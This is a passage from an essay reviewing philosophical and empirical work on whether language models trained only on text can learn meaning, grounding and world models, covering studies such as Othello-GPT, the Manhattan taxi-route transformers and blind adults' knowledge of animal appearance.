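Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, in *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), reject Bender and Koller's first step, that meaning needs that connection. They argue that much of a word's meaning is its *conceptual role*, or how its concept relates to other concepts. This works well for words such as "if" and "unicorn", which don't refer to anything in the world. It works less well for "cat" if another concept can have the same pattern of relations. But such coincidences become rarer the more people write, since in a corpus where "cat" meant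 dog, people would also have to write that "cats" bark and fetch sticks.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject the second step, that a model's data are only form. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, they draw on a philosophical tradition in which a word's reference depends on its history and not only on what its user knows. Hilary Putnam, a founder of that tradition, couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other English speakers could tell them apart. If ants happened to trace the word in sand, it wouldn't refer to anything. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the words in a corpus are like Putnam's because they come from people who used them to talk about things, so a model might inherit their reference.

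On this account, whether a model's words refer to things depends partly on whether the model counts as a member of the linguistic community. This is a reasonable answer about reference, but it makes referring so easy that it doesn't matter for competence. Someone who has only overheard a mathematician's name can refer to that person without being able to say anything useful about the mathematics.

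Mollo and Millière require more. On their account, an internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and a history of selection gave it the function of doing so. A text-only model can meet the information condition because writers' words depend on the world. Training can supply the function, most clearly when it rewards a model for true answers. The case is harder to make for a base model, because next-token prediction selects internal states that help predict what people write, and perhaps their function is only to track that. They also hold that reference doesn't require a camera or a robot body, and that adding one isn't enough, because a system can receive images without its states having the function of representing what the images show.

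### Understanding without senses

Bender and Koller define meaning by the speaker's intentions, but Grice distinguished what a speaker means on some occasion from what an expression means in the language (its standing meaning). Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use his distinction to separate two ways a model might fall short. A model might have no intentions to communicate and still have learned the standing meaning of "bear", and standing meaning is what it needs for most written tasks.

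In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), David Chalmers argues that there could be a *pure thinker*, a being that thinks but has never had any senses. It could reason about numbers, logic and its own existence, for example. If such a being is possible, the lack of senses doesn't by itself rule out thought or understanding in a language model. Chalmers doesn't claim this proves that language models think, and a pure thinker might still be unable to grasp what red looks like. But the argument counts against Harnad's view that all meaning must ultimately come from sensory categories.

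In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe text generation as a random walk on a graph in which words are linked by learned probabilities. They argue that nothing in the walk distinguishes truth from falsehood, so a true sentence appears only when the probabilities happen to match the facts. On their account, scale makes the text more fluent but doesn't change this.

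The description is accurate but proves less than Quattrociocchi and colleagues suppose, because it fits anything that writes one word after another, including a careful person. The probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so the important question is how the system computes them. The small transformers described earlier computed theirs from an estimate of the hidden state of the source. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also give the example of a model that reads the threat "say that again and see what happens" in a transcript and takes it as a neutral remark, since it can't hear the speaker's voice. But a person reading the same transcript can't hear the voice either, and will usually recognise the threat from the words. Their report that models remain less reliable than people at detecting sarcasm in text is better evidence, because both have the same input.

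In its chapter on understanding, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) found no definitive reason why foundation models could never understand language, but also no guarantee that they could. Later philosophical arguments have not settled the question, partly because people who agree about everything a model can do may still disagree about whether to call that understanding.

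### How closely text matches perception

Experiments can show whether text contains the structure of the perceived world. Suppose a learner knows from text that the eight compass directions form a ring, with northeast between north and east, but doesn't know which way any of them points. There are 40,320 ways to match eight names to eight directions, but only 16 keep the ring in order (eight rotations and their mirror images). Once the learner is shown which way north is, two remain, and showing it east leaves one. A learner that didn't know the order would need to be shown seven directions.

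Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested this idea on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). Their prompts paired direction words with small number grids in which one number marked a position, and colour words with the numeric codes computers use for colours. From a few such examples, the largest GPT-3 model could often name directions and colours missing from the examples.

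The model might have remembered colour codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole space, which gave every word a new position but preserved the relations between words. The largest model could still generalise. It did far worse when they assigned the words to positions at random, which destroyed the relations. The grids and codes were text, so the model never connected a word to anything it saw. But the experiment is good evidence that the model had already learned most of the structure from text, and needed only a few examples to learn what the words stood for.

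In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and three colleagues compared language models with models trained only on images. They gave captions to the language models and the matching pictures to the image models, then measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours in one model's representations overlapped with those in the other's. Language models that were better at predicting text had more overlap with the image models. They propose that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world.

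Their theoretical argument is that pictures and sentences are records of the same events. Under some conditions, a model that learns which events occur together will place events a and b at a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

plus a constant. This depends on how often the events occur together and not on whether the record is in pixels or words. The argument holds strictly only if each kind of record captures the events completely. The measured agreement was also modest. The highest scores were around 0.16, where 1 is perfect, so on average the lists shared fewer than two of their ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this counts as strong agreement.

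*It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025) tested whether words can be paired with pictures using only the distances between words and the distances between pictures, with no examples of correct pairs. The method succeeded for many small sets of categories. This task resembles Harnad's easier case, in which a codebreaker who already knows one system works out another from its structure. A text-only model has no pictures to compare, so it is like the learner without a first language. Still, the result shows that the structure of text can be specific enough to identify what some words stand for.

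Two papers from 2026 weaken the general hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* reports that larger networks get higher scores on common measures of similarity even when they have nothing in common. Correcting for this removed most of the apparent agreement in overall structure, but text and image models still tended to agree about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that agreement drops substantially when researchers compare millions of items instead of about a thousand. With so many items, the nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog are pictures of very similar dogs, and captions rarely include enough detail to distinguish them. Text therefore seems to recover broad categories better than fine detail.

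### Performance and grounding

Bender and Koller gave their bear message to GPT-2, which produced nothing useful. Later models are much better at such questions. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, gives the example of asking GPT-4o what will happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch shorter than the others. He argues that language models draw reasonable conclusions about a wide range of subjects, including physical objects, numbers and other people's goals, and that no AI system without extensive training on language can do the same.

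Rothschild explains this by how compact language is. Half a minute of very poor video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, and all of *War and Peace* takes up about 3. Because people describe mainly the facts they care about, predicting text involves far fewer possibilities than predicting video. The models he discusses had training beyond text prediction, so their success doesn't establish what a base model can do. It does count heavily against the claim that a system must connect words to things through its own senses before it can reason about new situations. A defender of Bender and Koller could still say that the models were just trained on enough similar text, but then the limit would come from what the corpus covers rather than from the nature of words.

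Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence as four abilities: motivation, prediction, understanding causes and learning from experience. They argue that all of these except prediction require grounding. A system needs an outside standard to prefer one state to another, and it has to act and see the results to learn what causes what. They say none of this requires a body, because the environment can be digital. Their example is a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn money, learning which methods pay best.

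Ma and Narayanan's evidence that prediction needs no grounding is that language models pass the Turing test. This assumes that the models' words are ungrounded, but an appendix to their paper leaves open whether text alone can ground them. If it can, the models' success isn't a case of prediction without grounding. They reply that their main argument still holds, because intelligence would require grounding whatever its source.

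Ma and Narayanan's argument is also less of an obstacle to text prediction than its title suggests, because they think a pure predictor mostly lacks goals and feedback, not the meanings of words. Their claim about causes is too strong as stated. Lampinen and colleagues' network learned how to experiment from recorded actions alone, though it still had to act to find the causes in a new case. A base model connected to a program that runs its code and returns the error messages would get feedback on its actions entirely in text.

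## Facts and skills that text leaves out

Even if words can carry meaning without the senses, a corpus may be incomplete because people never wrote down much of what they know. A baker can tell by touch when dough is ready, and anyone who has carried a full cup upstairs knows roughly how far it can tilt before it spills. The record premise fails if general intelligence needs a lot of this knowledge and a model can't work it out from text.

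### What a child sees

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has tried to estimate how much is missing. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and now runs a company that is developing alternatives to language models. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports a recent version of his calculation. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet, and each token takes up about 3 bytes:

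20 to 30 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 to 90 terabytes.

A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes.

LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes. According to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, he told a summit in India in 2026 that people upload that much data to YouTube every 30 minutes. He concluded that "we cannot reach human-level intelligence by training only on text".

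LeCun's estimate for vision is very rough. Gamble's *AI for the Real World* explains that each eye has about a million nerve fibres, and that LeCun assumes each fibre carries one byte per second. In 2023 he assumed ten bytes per second. Business Today's *‘Humans get a lot smarter than that’* quotes that earlier estimate, in which a two-year-old had seen 30 times as much data as a language model was trained on. At one byte per second, the child would have seen only about three times as much.

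More importantly, two roughly equal totals can't show that one source of data is enough and the other isn't. A byte count is also a poor measure of how much there is to learn. By LeCun's method, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, as much as 2,400 copies of *War and Peace*.

LeCun considers the high redundancy of visual data an advantage. He said in Business Today, in effect, that more can be learned from video than from text because video repeats the same information in different ways. This is reasonable, since a child who sees thousands of things fall can learn that unsupported things fall. Nothing can be learned from a stream of random bits, which has no redundancy. But if repetition makes data useful, the number of bytes is the wrong measure. It would be better to ask which regularities appear in vision and not in text, and which tasks depend on them.

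Not all of the visual data is useful either. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that much of the detail in a video is impossible to predict, so a learner has to discard it and predict what remains. He had hoped for at least ten years that predicting video would teach a machine how the world works, and was surprised that simple prediction worked so well for text instead. Writers have already discarded most of the unpredictable detail, but they may also have discarded some detail that a learner needs.

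LeCun has a stronger argument about efficiency. In a debate described in The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, he pointed out that children learn about gravity and the permanence of objects within months. Children also need far fewer words than language models do. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, estimates in *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models* that a ten-year-old has heard about 100 million words, whereas GPT-3 trained on about 500 billion. Ng finds the comparison encouraging for learning from text, because the writing of billions of people partly makes up for a model's lack of senses. Needing 5,000 times as many words is a serious weakness on Chollet's reading of general intelligence, but not on the breadth reading, which considers only the abilities a model ends up with.

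### What people born blind know

People born blind receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data in LeCun's calculation, yet they are generally intelligent, so general intelligence doesn't require vision. They can still hear, touch and move around, which makes them an imperfect comparison for a text-only model. But few of them have touched a hippopotamus, so much of what they know about its appearance must come from language.

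Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested this knowledge in 20 adults who were blind from birth and 20 sighted adults with the same average age and education. In one task, participants sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. The researchers recorded how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, and correlated the results. They also measured how consistently sighted people described each property, using an index on which higher values mean the property is easier to put into words.

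| Property | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people described it |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people knew the least about colour, though they should have known the most about it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Sighted people consistently sorted animals into the same colour piles, such as white for polar bears, sheep and swans, but blind people's piles showed no such groups.

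Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Nearly all said that pigeons have feathers, as birds do. When they picked the odd shape out of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, 63% chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Most sighted people chose the parrot, because ostriches and giraffes both have long necks and legs. Half the blind participants thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% thought the same of elephants. More than half said that sharks have scales, compared with 20% of sighted people. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so inference was more accurate than sight in this case.

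Inference fails for colour because knowing an animal's kind reveals little about its colour. *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way*, by Rosen, describes a follow-up study in which Bedny and others found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. Yet both groups understood in the same way why things have the colours they do. They agree, for example, that two strawberries are more likely to match in colour than two cars. Blind people seem to understand the principles but lack some arbitrary facts, which somebody has to tell them.

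A language model may do better on those arbitrary facts, because it is trained on far more language than anyone hears. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, note that models trained on text can name the colours of common objects. They asked 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 to guess how many colours various objects have. For instance, a fairy-tale book should have many and an instruction manual few. On average, a sighted person's guesses correlated with those of a sighted reference group at 0.72, and a blind person's at 0.59. Guesses by people in either group correlated with GPT-4's at 0.50.

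When asked to explain its answer about the manual, GPT-4 referred to manuals it had "seen". It had learned mostly from text written by sighted people, and had picked up their way of giving reasons as well as some of their knowledge. Hauptman and colleagues call this version of GPT-4 text-only, but other researchers report that GPT-4's training included images, so it may not have learned everything it got right from text.

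### What goes without saying

People seldom mention what their readers already know. Someone who writes that they ate a banana doesn't add that it was yellow, but might well mention that it was green. Researchers call this *reporting bias*, and Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme measured it in 2013 by counting short sequences of words in large collections of text. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) later looked for it in descriptions of colour. It found that writers mentioned colour less often for objects with one typical colour, such as bananas, than for objects that come in several. The colours they mentioned for the first group were also a poorer guide to the objects' real colours.

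An invented example shows how far this can distort the record. Suppose that 95% of bananas are yellow and 5% are green, and that writers mention the colour of 1% of the yellow ones and 40% of the green ones. For every 10,000 bananas they write about, they call 95 yellow and 200 green. A perfect predictor of their text would therefore give "green" a probability of 68% when the next word is a banana's colour.

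More text of this kind doesn't help, as with the two clinics whose notes were identical. If half of all bananas were green, and writers mentioned the colour of 1.9% of the yellow ones and 4% of the green ones, the text would again contain 95 mentions of yellow bananas and 200 of green ones.

But a corpus also contains picture books and language courses that say bananas are yellow, and complaints from shoppers whose bananas were still green. A perfect predictor would predict "green" in a passing description and "yellow" after the question "What colour are bananas?", because those are the words people use in each place. Reporting bias is therefore a serious problem for a learner that only counts which words occur together, but much less serious for one that also learns when people bother to mention something.

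The remaining problem is facts that nobody has had a reason to state, such as whether a wet sock would stay on a doorknob. There are too many for any corpus to list. People work them out from general knowledge, in this case of cloth, water and doorknobs, much as the blind participants worked out that pigeons have feathers. A model has to do the same, so the corpus needs to contain enough general knowledge for such inferences, plus any exceptions that the inferences would miss.

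### Knowledge people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi pointed out that "we can know more than we can tell". He called such knowledge *tacit*. People can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't say how they do it, and most cyclists can't explain how they stay upright.

Polanyi worked out the answer for cyclists. A rider who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and the curve pushes the bicycle upright again. For a lean of angle θ at speed v, the curve that balances the bicycle has a radius of

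r = v² / (g tan θ),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second and a lean of 5 degrees, the radius is about 29 metres. At half that speed it is about 7 metres, so a slow rider has to turn four times as sharply. Knowing the formula doesn't help a beginner, because nobody can measure the angle and do the arithmetic in time.

In this example, the word "tacit" blurs the difference between knowing a rule and being able to apply it. Physicists have written down the rule for balancing, but a rider can't teach someone in writing to apply it in a fraction of a second. This is a limit on what people can do with written instructions. A computer that receives the lean and speed as numbers could apply the formula fast enough, though it would still need sensors and a motor. Somebody could also record thousands of rides as lists of angles, speeds and steering movements, and a next-token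 predictor could train on those lists as text. They are missing from the corpus because few people have had a reason to publish them.

Tacit knowledge can also leave a full record without anyone explaining it. Native English speakers write "a big red balloon" rather than "a red big balloon", though few could state the rule. They follow it in nearly everything they write, so a model can learn it from their sentences. A model can also learn a lawyer's sense of what a judge will accept, if the corpus includes the lawyer's briefs and the judgments. Text records much less of a skill that produces something other than text, such as a violinist's bowing or a baker's kneading. People write about both, but their descriptions leave out most of what the hands do.

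The lack of physical skills matters less for general intelligence than it may seem to. Hendrycks and colleagues leave these skills out of their definition, and people don't consider someone much less intelligent for being unable to play the violin. The lack matters more when a written task depends on physical experience. Someone who asks why their bread came out dense needs an adviser who knows what under-kneaded dough is like. A text-only model can repeat the tests that bakers describe, such as stretching dough to see whether it tears, but it can't help with differences that bakers feel and have never described.

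### Comparing models with people on the senses

Psychologists have asked people to rate how strongly they connect words with each sense and with movements of each part of the body. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used these ratings to test what models learn about concepts from text. They asked four models to rate about 4,442 words, with the same instructions that people had received. Seven of the rating scales covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a thing is. Six covered the senses ("How much do you experience 'flower' by smelling?"), and five covered actions with parts of the body, such as the hands or torso.

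People don't agree perfectly with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues checked, on each scale, whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. The table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

| Model | Training included images | General properties (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Body movements (of 5) |
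|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which were trained without images, fell short of people on every scale for the senses and for movement. They did reasonably well on the general properties, which suggests that they understood the task. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the scales most closely related to vision, and Gemini's gains over PaLM followed the same pattern more weakly. These gains are consistent with images supplying something that text lacked, but GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Gemini, though also trained on images, matched people on none of the sensory scales.

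Xu and colleagues suggest that movement was the hardest area either because people write about it less or because knowledge of it depends more on having a body. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a later paper on such ratings, mentions that models improved substantially when other researchers trained them further on some of the human ratings. This favours the first explanation, because the ratings are words and numbers and gave the models no contact with the world. At least part of the gap therefore comes from what people wrote, and more text of the right kind can narrow it.

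The test is also very unlike most tasks that require intelligence. A model has to estimate how much people in general experience a flower with their torso, which amounts to predicting survey answers. It could do badly at this and still give good advice about growing flowers, just as a blind botanist could.

### Reasoning about the physical world

LeCun thinks the missing knowledge shows most clearly in physical tasks. He told the summit in India that no robot can yet do what a cat can. This is a fair criticism of AI as a whole, but robots also need motors, sensors and fast control, so their failures don't show how much a text predictor has learned about the physical world. A better test is to describe a physical situation to the model in words and ask what will happen. Models have done well on some such questions, including Rothschild's about the toilet roll on the uneven table, though they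 had training beyond text prediction.

When a description is long, the model also has to keep track of what changes. Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, invented a game called FLUX and wrote its rules in English. Leading language models played it from the text alone and won about 11% of their games. They made illegal moves, lost track of the game's state and planned only a short way ahead. The researchers also turned the rules into a simulator and used reinforcement learning to train other programs in it. Those programs saw the exact state of the game at every turn and won about 79%.

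Alaswad and colleagues argue that predicting sequences of words is a poor way to learn how a situation develops. The language models they tested did worse than programs that had practised the game, but the comparison was uneven because those programs also didn't have to work out the game's state from a description. The result also counts against the idea that the text was missing something, since the researchers built the simulator from the English rules, which therefore contained everything a player needed. The language models had trouble using those rules, which is a problem for the attainment or sufficiency premise.

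Descriptions of real situations usually leave something out. If someone writes that a ladder is leaning against a wall, the reader can't tell whether it will slip, because that depends on its angle and on how rough the floor is. A person in the room can see both, but the reader has to ask.

### The size and gaps of the written record

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expect developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue. They work at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, and 300 trillion remains its main estimate. At 3 bytes per token, that would be 900 terabytes, or about eight times LeCun's figure for a four-year-old's visual data.

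That figure leaves out low-quality text and allows for training on the same text several times, so it is not a count of different sentences. As Silicon Canals points out, further passes over the same books and websites don't create new human observations. They may help a model learn more from that text, but a fact that nobody recorded will still be missing.

The estimate covers only public text. People write a great deal that never becomes public, including emails, medical records, internal reports and messages between colleagues. This text often contains what published text leaves out, such as why a company abandoned a design or which step in a manual doesn't work. A developer could train on it if the owners agreed. Other working knowledge passes only by word of mouth. A technician may tell an apprentice that a certain pump rattles for a day before it fails, and neither writes it down.

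Writing also covers some people far better than others. It is only about 5,500 years old, by Ng's account, while speech goes back roughly 100,000 years. Many of the roughly 7,000 languages spoken today have little or no written literature, and their speakers' knowledge of local plants, weather and farming reaches the corpus mainly through visitors who wrote about it in another language. That knowledge hardly matters for proving theorems, but it could be more useful than anything else in the corpus to someone growing food on a particular hillside.

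Text also underreports failures, even in well-documented fields. Suppose that one experiment in ten succeeds, and that researchers publish 90% of the successes and 5% of the failures. Out of 1,000 experiments, the record would contain 90 successes and 45 failures, a success rate of 67% instead of 10%. Experienced scientists know that most experiments fail, and they often say so in interviews and on forums, so a model can learn the general rate from their remarks. But it can't learn from them what the 855 unpublished failures were or why they failed, which a newcomer to the laboratory would usually find out by asking a colleague.

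## Whether trained networks find the process behind their data

Even if a corpus determines the right function, the network may be unable to represent it, or training may fail to find it. Theorists settled long ago what networks can represent. Experiments on what training finds are more recent, and their results conflict.

### What universal approximation guarantees

In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a very simple neural network can represent almost any function, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published a similar proof the same year. A network with one layer of N units computes

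g(x) = Σ aᵢ σ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and the aᵢ, wᵢ and bᵢ are parameters. The *universal approximation theorem* states that for any continuous function f, any bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, some N and some choice of parameters keep g within that margin of f.

A large wᵢ makes the S-curve so steep that it is nearly a step, and enough steps make a staircase that follows any curve. For f(x) = x² between 0 and 1, steps 0.01 wide keep the error below 0.02, because the curve never rises by more than that within one step. But at x = 2, where x² is 4, the same staircase gives about 1. A staircase also needs far more steps as inputs are added. With ten inputs instead of one, a grid this fine has 10²⁰ cells.

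The theorem concerns *expressiveness*, which is whether suitable parameters exist. It doesn't establish *learnability*, which is whether a practical amount of data and computation is enough to find them. For example, a transformer has ample depth to compute parity, but gradient descent can't find the rule from long strings and their answers.

When many functions fit the data, a learner also has to choose one. Its tendency to choose some functions over others is called its *inductive bias*. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem shows that every learner needs one. Suppose a function assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and the learner has seen six of the answers. Four functions fit those answers. If all four are equally likely, every learner gets one of the two remaining answers right on average. A learner does better only when its bias suits the process that produced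 the data, so the attainment premise depends on which functions gradient descent tends to select.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

Researchers can test whether a network finds the process behind its data by using a small world where they know the process. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the whole board, which a list of moves doesn't show.

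Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It started with no information about the rules or which squares were neighbours. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy after removing all games that began with a particular one of the four opening moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

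They then trained *probes*, which are small classifiers that predict a fact from a network's internal numbers. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the probe wasn't computing the board by itself.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the most important experiment tested whether changing the internal board changed the predicted moves. Li and colleagues altered the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Measured against that board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 mistakes without the change and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach, which the network can't have memorised.

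Simpler probes, which only take weighted sums, had misread at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), by Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg, explained why. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so its colour depends on the parity of two facts, which no weighted sum can compute. When the researchers used probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, weighted sums were enough, and they could control the network's moves with simple vector arithmetic.

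*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that such probes succeed even on a one-layer network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found similar board features in seven language models trained on the game.

Othello-GPT is the clearest case for the attainment premise. A network trained only to predict the next token learned to represent and use a hidden state that never appeared in its data. But the world had 64 squares and fixed rules, and the moves in the training games were chosen at random.

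### Maps inside models trained on text

Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for something similar in models of ordinary text in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They gave the Llama-2 base models tens of thousands of place names, along with news headlines and the names of historical figures and artworks. For each input they recorded the model's internal numbers, then fitted a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate latitude and longitude, or a date.

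For places around the world that Gurnee and Tegmark had left out of the fitting, the estimates from the largest model had an R² of about 0.91. When plotted, they form a recognisable world map. The estimates were much poorer for places within New York City. They also became less accurate when the researchers left out a whole country at a time, which suggests that part of what the weighted sum had learned was where each country is.

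This shows that training on text arranges facts about places in a way that reflects geography, although the text contains no map of the world. It is weaker evidence than Othello-GPT that networks find the process behind their data, because coordinates are fixed facts and web pages state many of them. A model could store where Lyon is without being able to work out what a traveller would pass on the way from there to Turin.

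### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point and a destination, followed by the direction taken at each intersection, such as north or south-west. The street network had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from the shortest routes, another from the shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks.

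Nearly every turn the models predicted was legal, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes between pairs of places it had not seen paired in training were the shortest possible. Transformers can in theory represent any system with finitely many states, so they were also expressive enough for the task.

Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that allows exactly the legal next tokens after every sequence has recovered the whole system. But a model can come close to perfect on this measure without learning anything about the system. In one of their examples, players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A column is a legal choice until it is full, so a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in over 99% of positions.

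They therefore tested longer sequences. Two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination should allow the same continuations. The shortest-path model scored 0.10 on this test of *compression*, where 1 is perfect, and the random-walk model scored 0.50. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and nonexistent flyovers above other streets. Random errors alone would not produce such a map, because when the researchers added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the result was much closer to the real map.

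The weakness mattered in practice when the model had to take detours. When the researchers replaced 1% of the shortest-path model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced half the turns, the share fell to zero.

In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas challenged the conclusion about the random-walk model. They examined the model's internal numbers instead of its routes and found a distinct pattern for almost every intersection. To test whether the model used these patterns, they placed the taxi one move from its goal and replaced the pattern for its position with that of another intersection beside the goal. The model then chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when they inserted the pattern of a random intersection. Another probe correctly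 predicted the next intersection from the current one and a turn for 89% of queries.

So the model had learned a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. It packs thousands of intersection patterns into a small part of its internal space, so the patterns overlap. When the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model picks a turn that is legal there. This happens most on long journeys when the goal is still far away. Such positions made up 5.4% of one test but only 0.1% of training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal after every move, the success rate with frequent detours rose from 63% to 72%.

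The reply changes the explanation for the failures more than the overall conclusion. More than a quarter of the detoured journeys still failed after the repair, and a taxi driver who knows every street but loses track of where the car is will still take wrong turns. The reply also does not improve the case for the other two models. The table combines detour results from Vafa and colleagues with probe results from Beckmann and colleagues. In the detour tests shown, Vafa and colleagues replaced three quarters of the turns. The last column weights all intersections equally, regardless of how often they are visited.

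| Training routes | Number of routes | Compression score | Valid routes with detours | Intersections a probe identified at least 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% |
| Varied shortest paths | 31 million | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 91 million | 0.50 | 51% | 99.6% |

The random-walk model had the most data, but quantity alone probably doesn't explain its advantage, because training on ten times as many shortest paths made little difference. Variety seems to matter more, since someone who always takes the best route never shows what happens after a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A model trained on championship games failed their tests, while one trained on random games did well, though the random-game model also had far more games.

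This is a problem for learning from human text, because published arguments are more like shortest paths than random walks. But text also includes some failed attempts, which the shortest-path data lacked.

Researchers have improved the maps by changing the training objective. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* describes training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. Ordinary training puts little pressure on a transformer to keep a compact summary of where it is on the map, and the new objective adds that pressure. Beckmann and colleagues compared two models of the same size trained on random walks, and found that this method raised the share of correctly predicted next intersections from 82% to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training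 a model to predict several tokens ahead improved compression on the shortest-path data. Both methods use the same records as before, so the argument could still hold even if ordinary next-token prediction turned out to be a poor way to find the function.

### Predicting orbits without the law of force

In the taxi experiments, the hidden process was a map. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, chose a process with a compact law. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

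F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law also covers falling apples and tides, which ellipses do not.

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions, which it did with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further on a small number of correct forces, reasoning that a network that already used Newton's law internally would easily learn to predict the others. Its force predictions were poor even for our own solar system. A program that searched for a formula to match these predictions found a different one for each sample of solar systems. In one sample, the formula made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance.

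Part of this test may have been unfair. The pull on a planet is proportional to its mass, but a heavier planet is also harder to move, so the planet's mass cancels out and its acceleration is GM/r², where M is the sun's mass. An orbit around a much heavier sun therefore reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, and a corpus of orbits barely determines the force, though it does determine the acceleration. This can't explain the whole failure, because the planet's mass is constant along a single orbit and the network still didn't recover how the force changes with distance.

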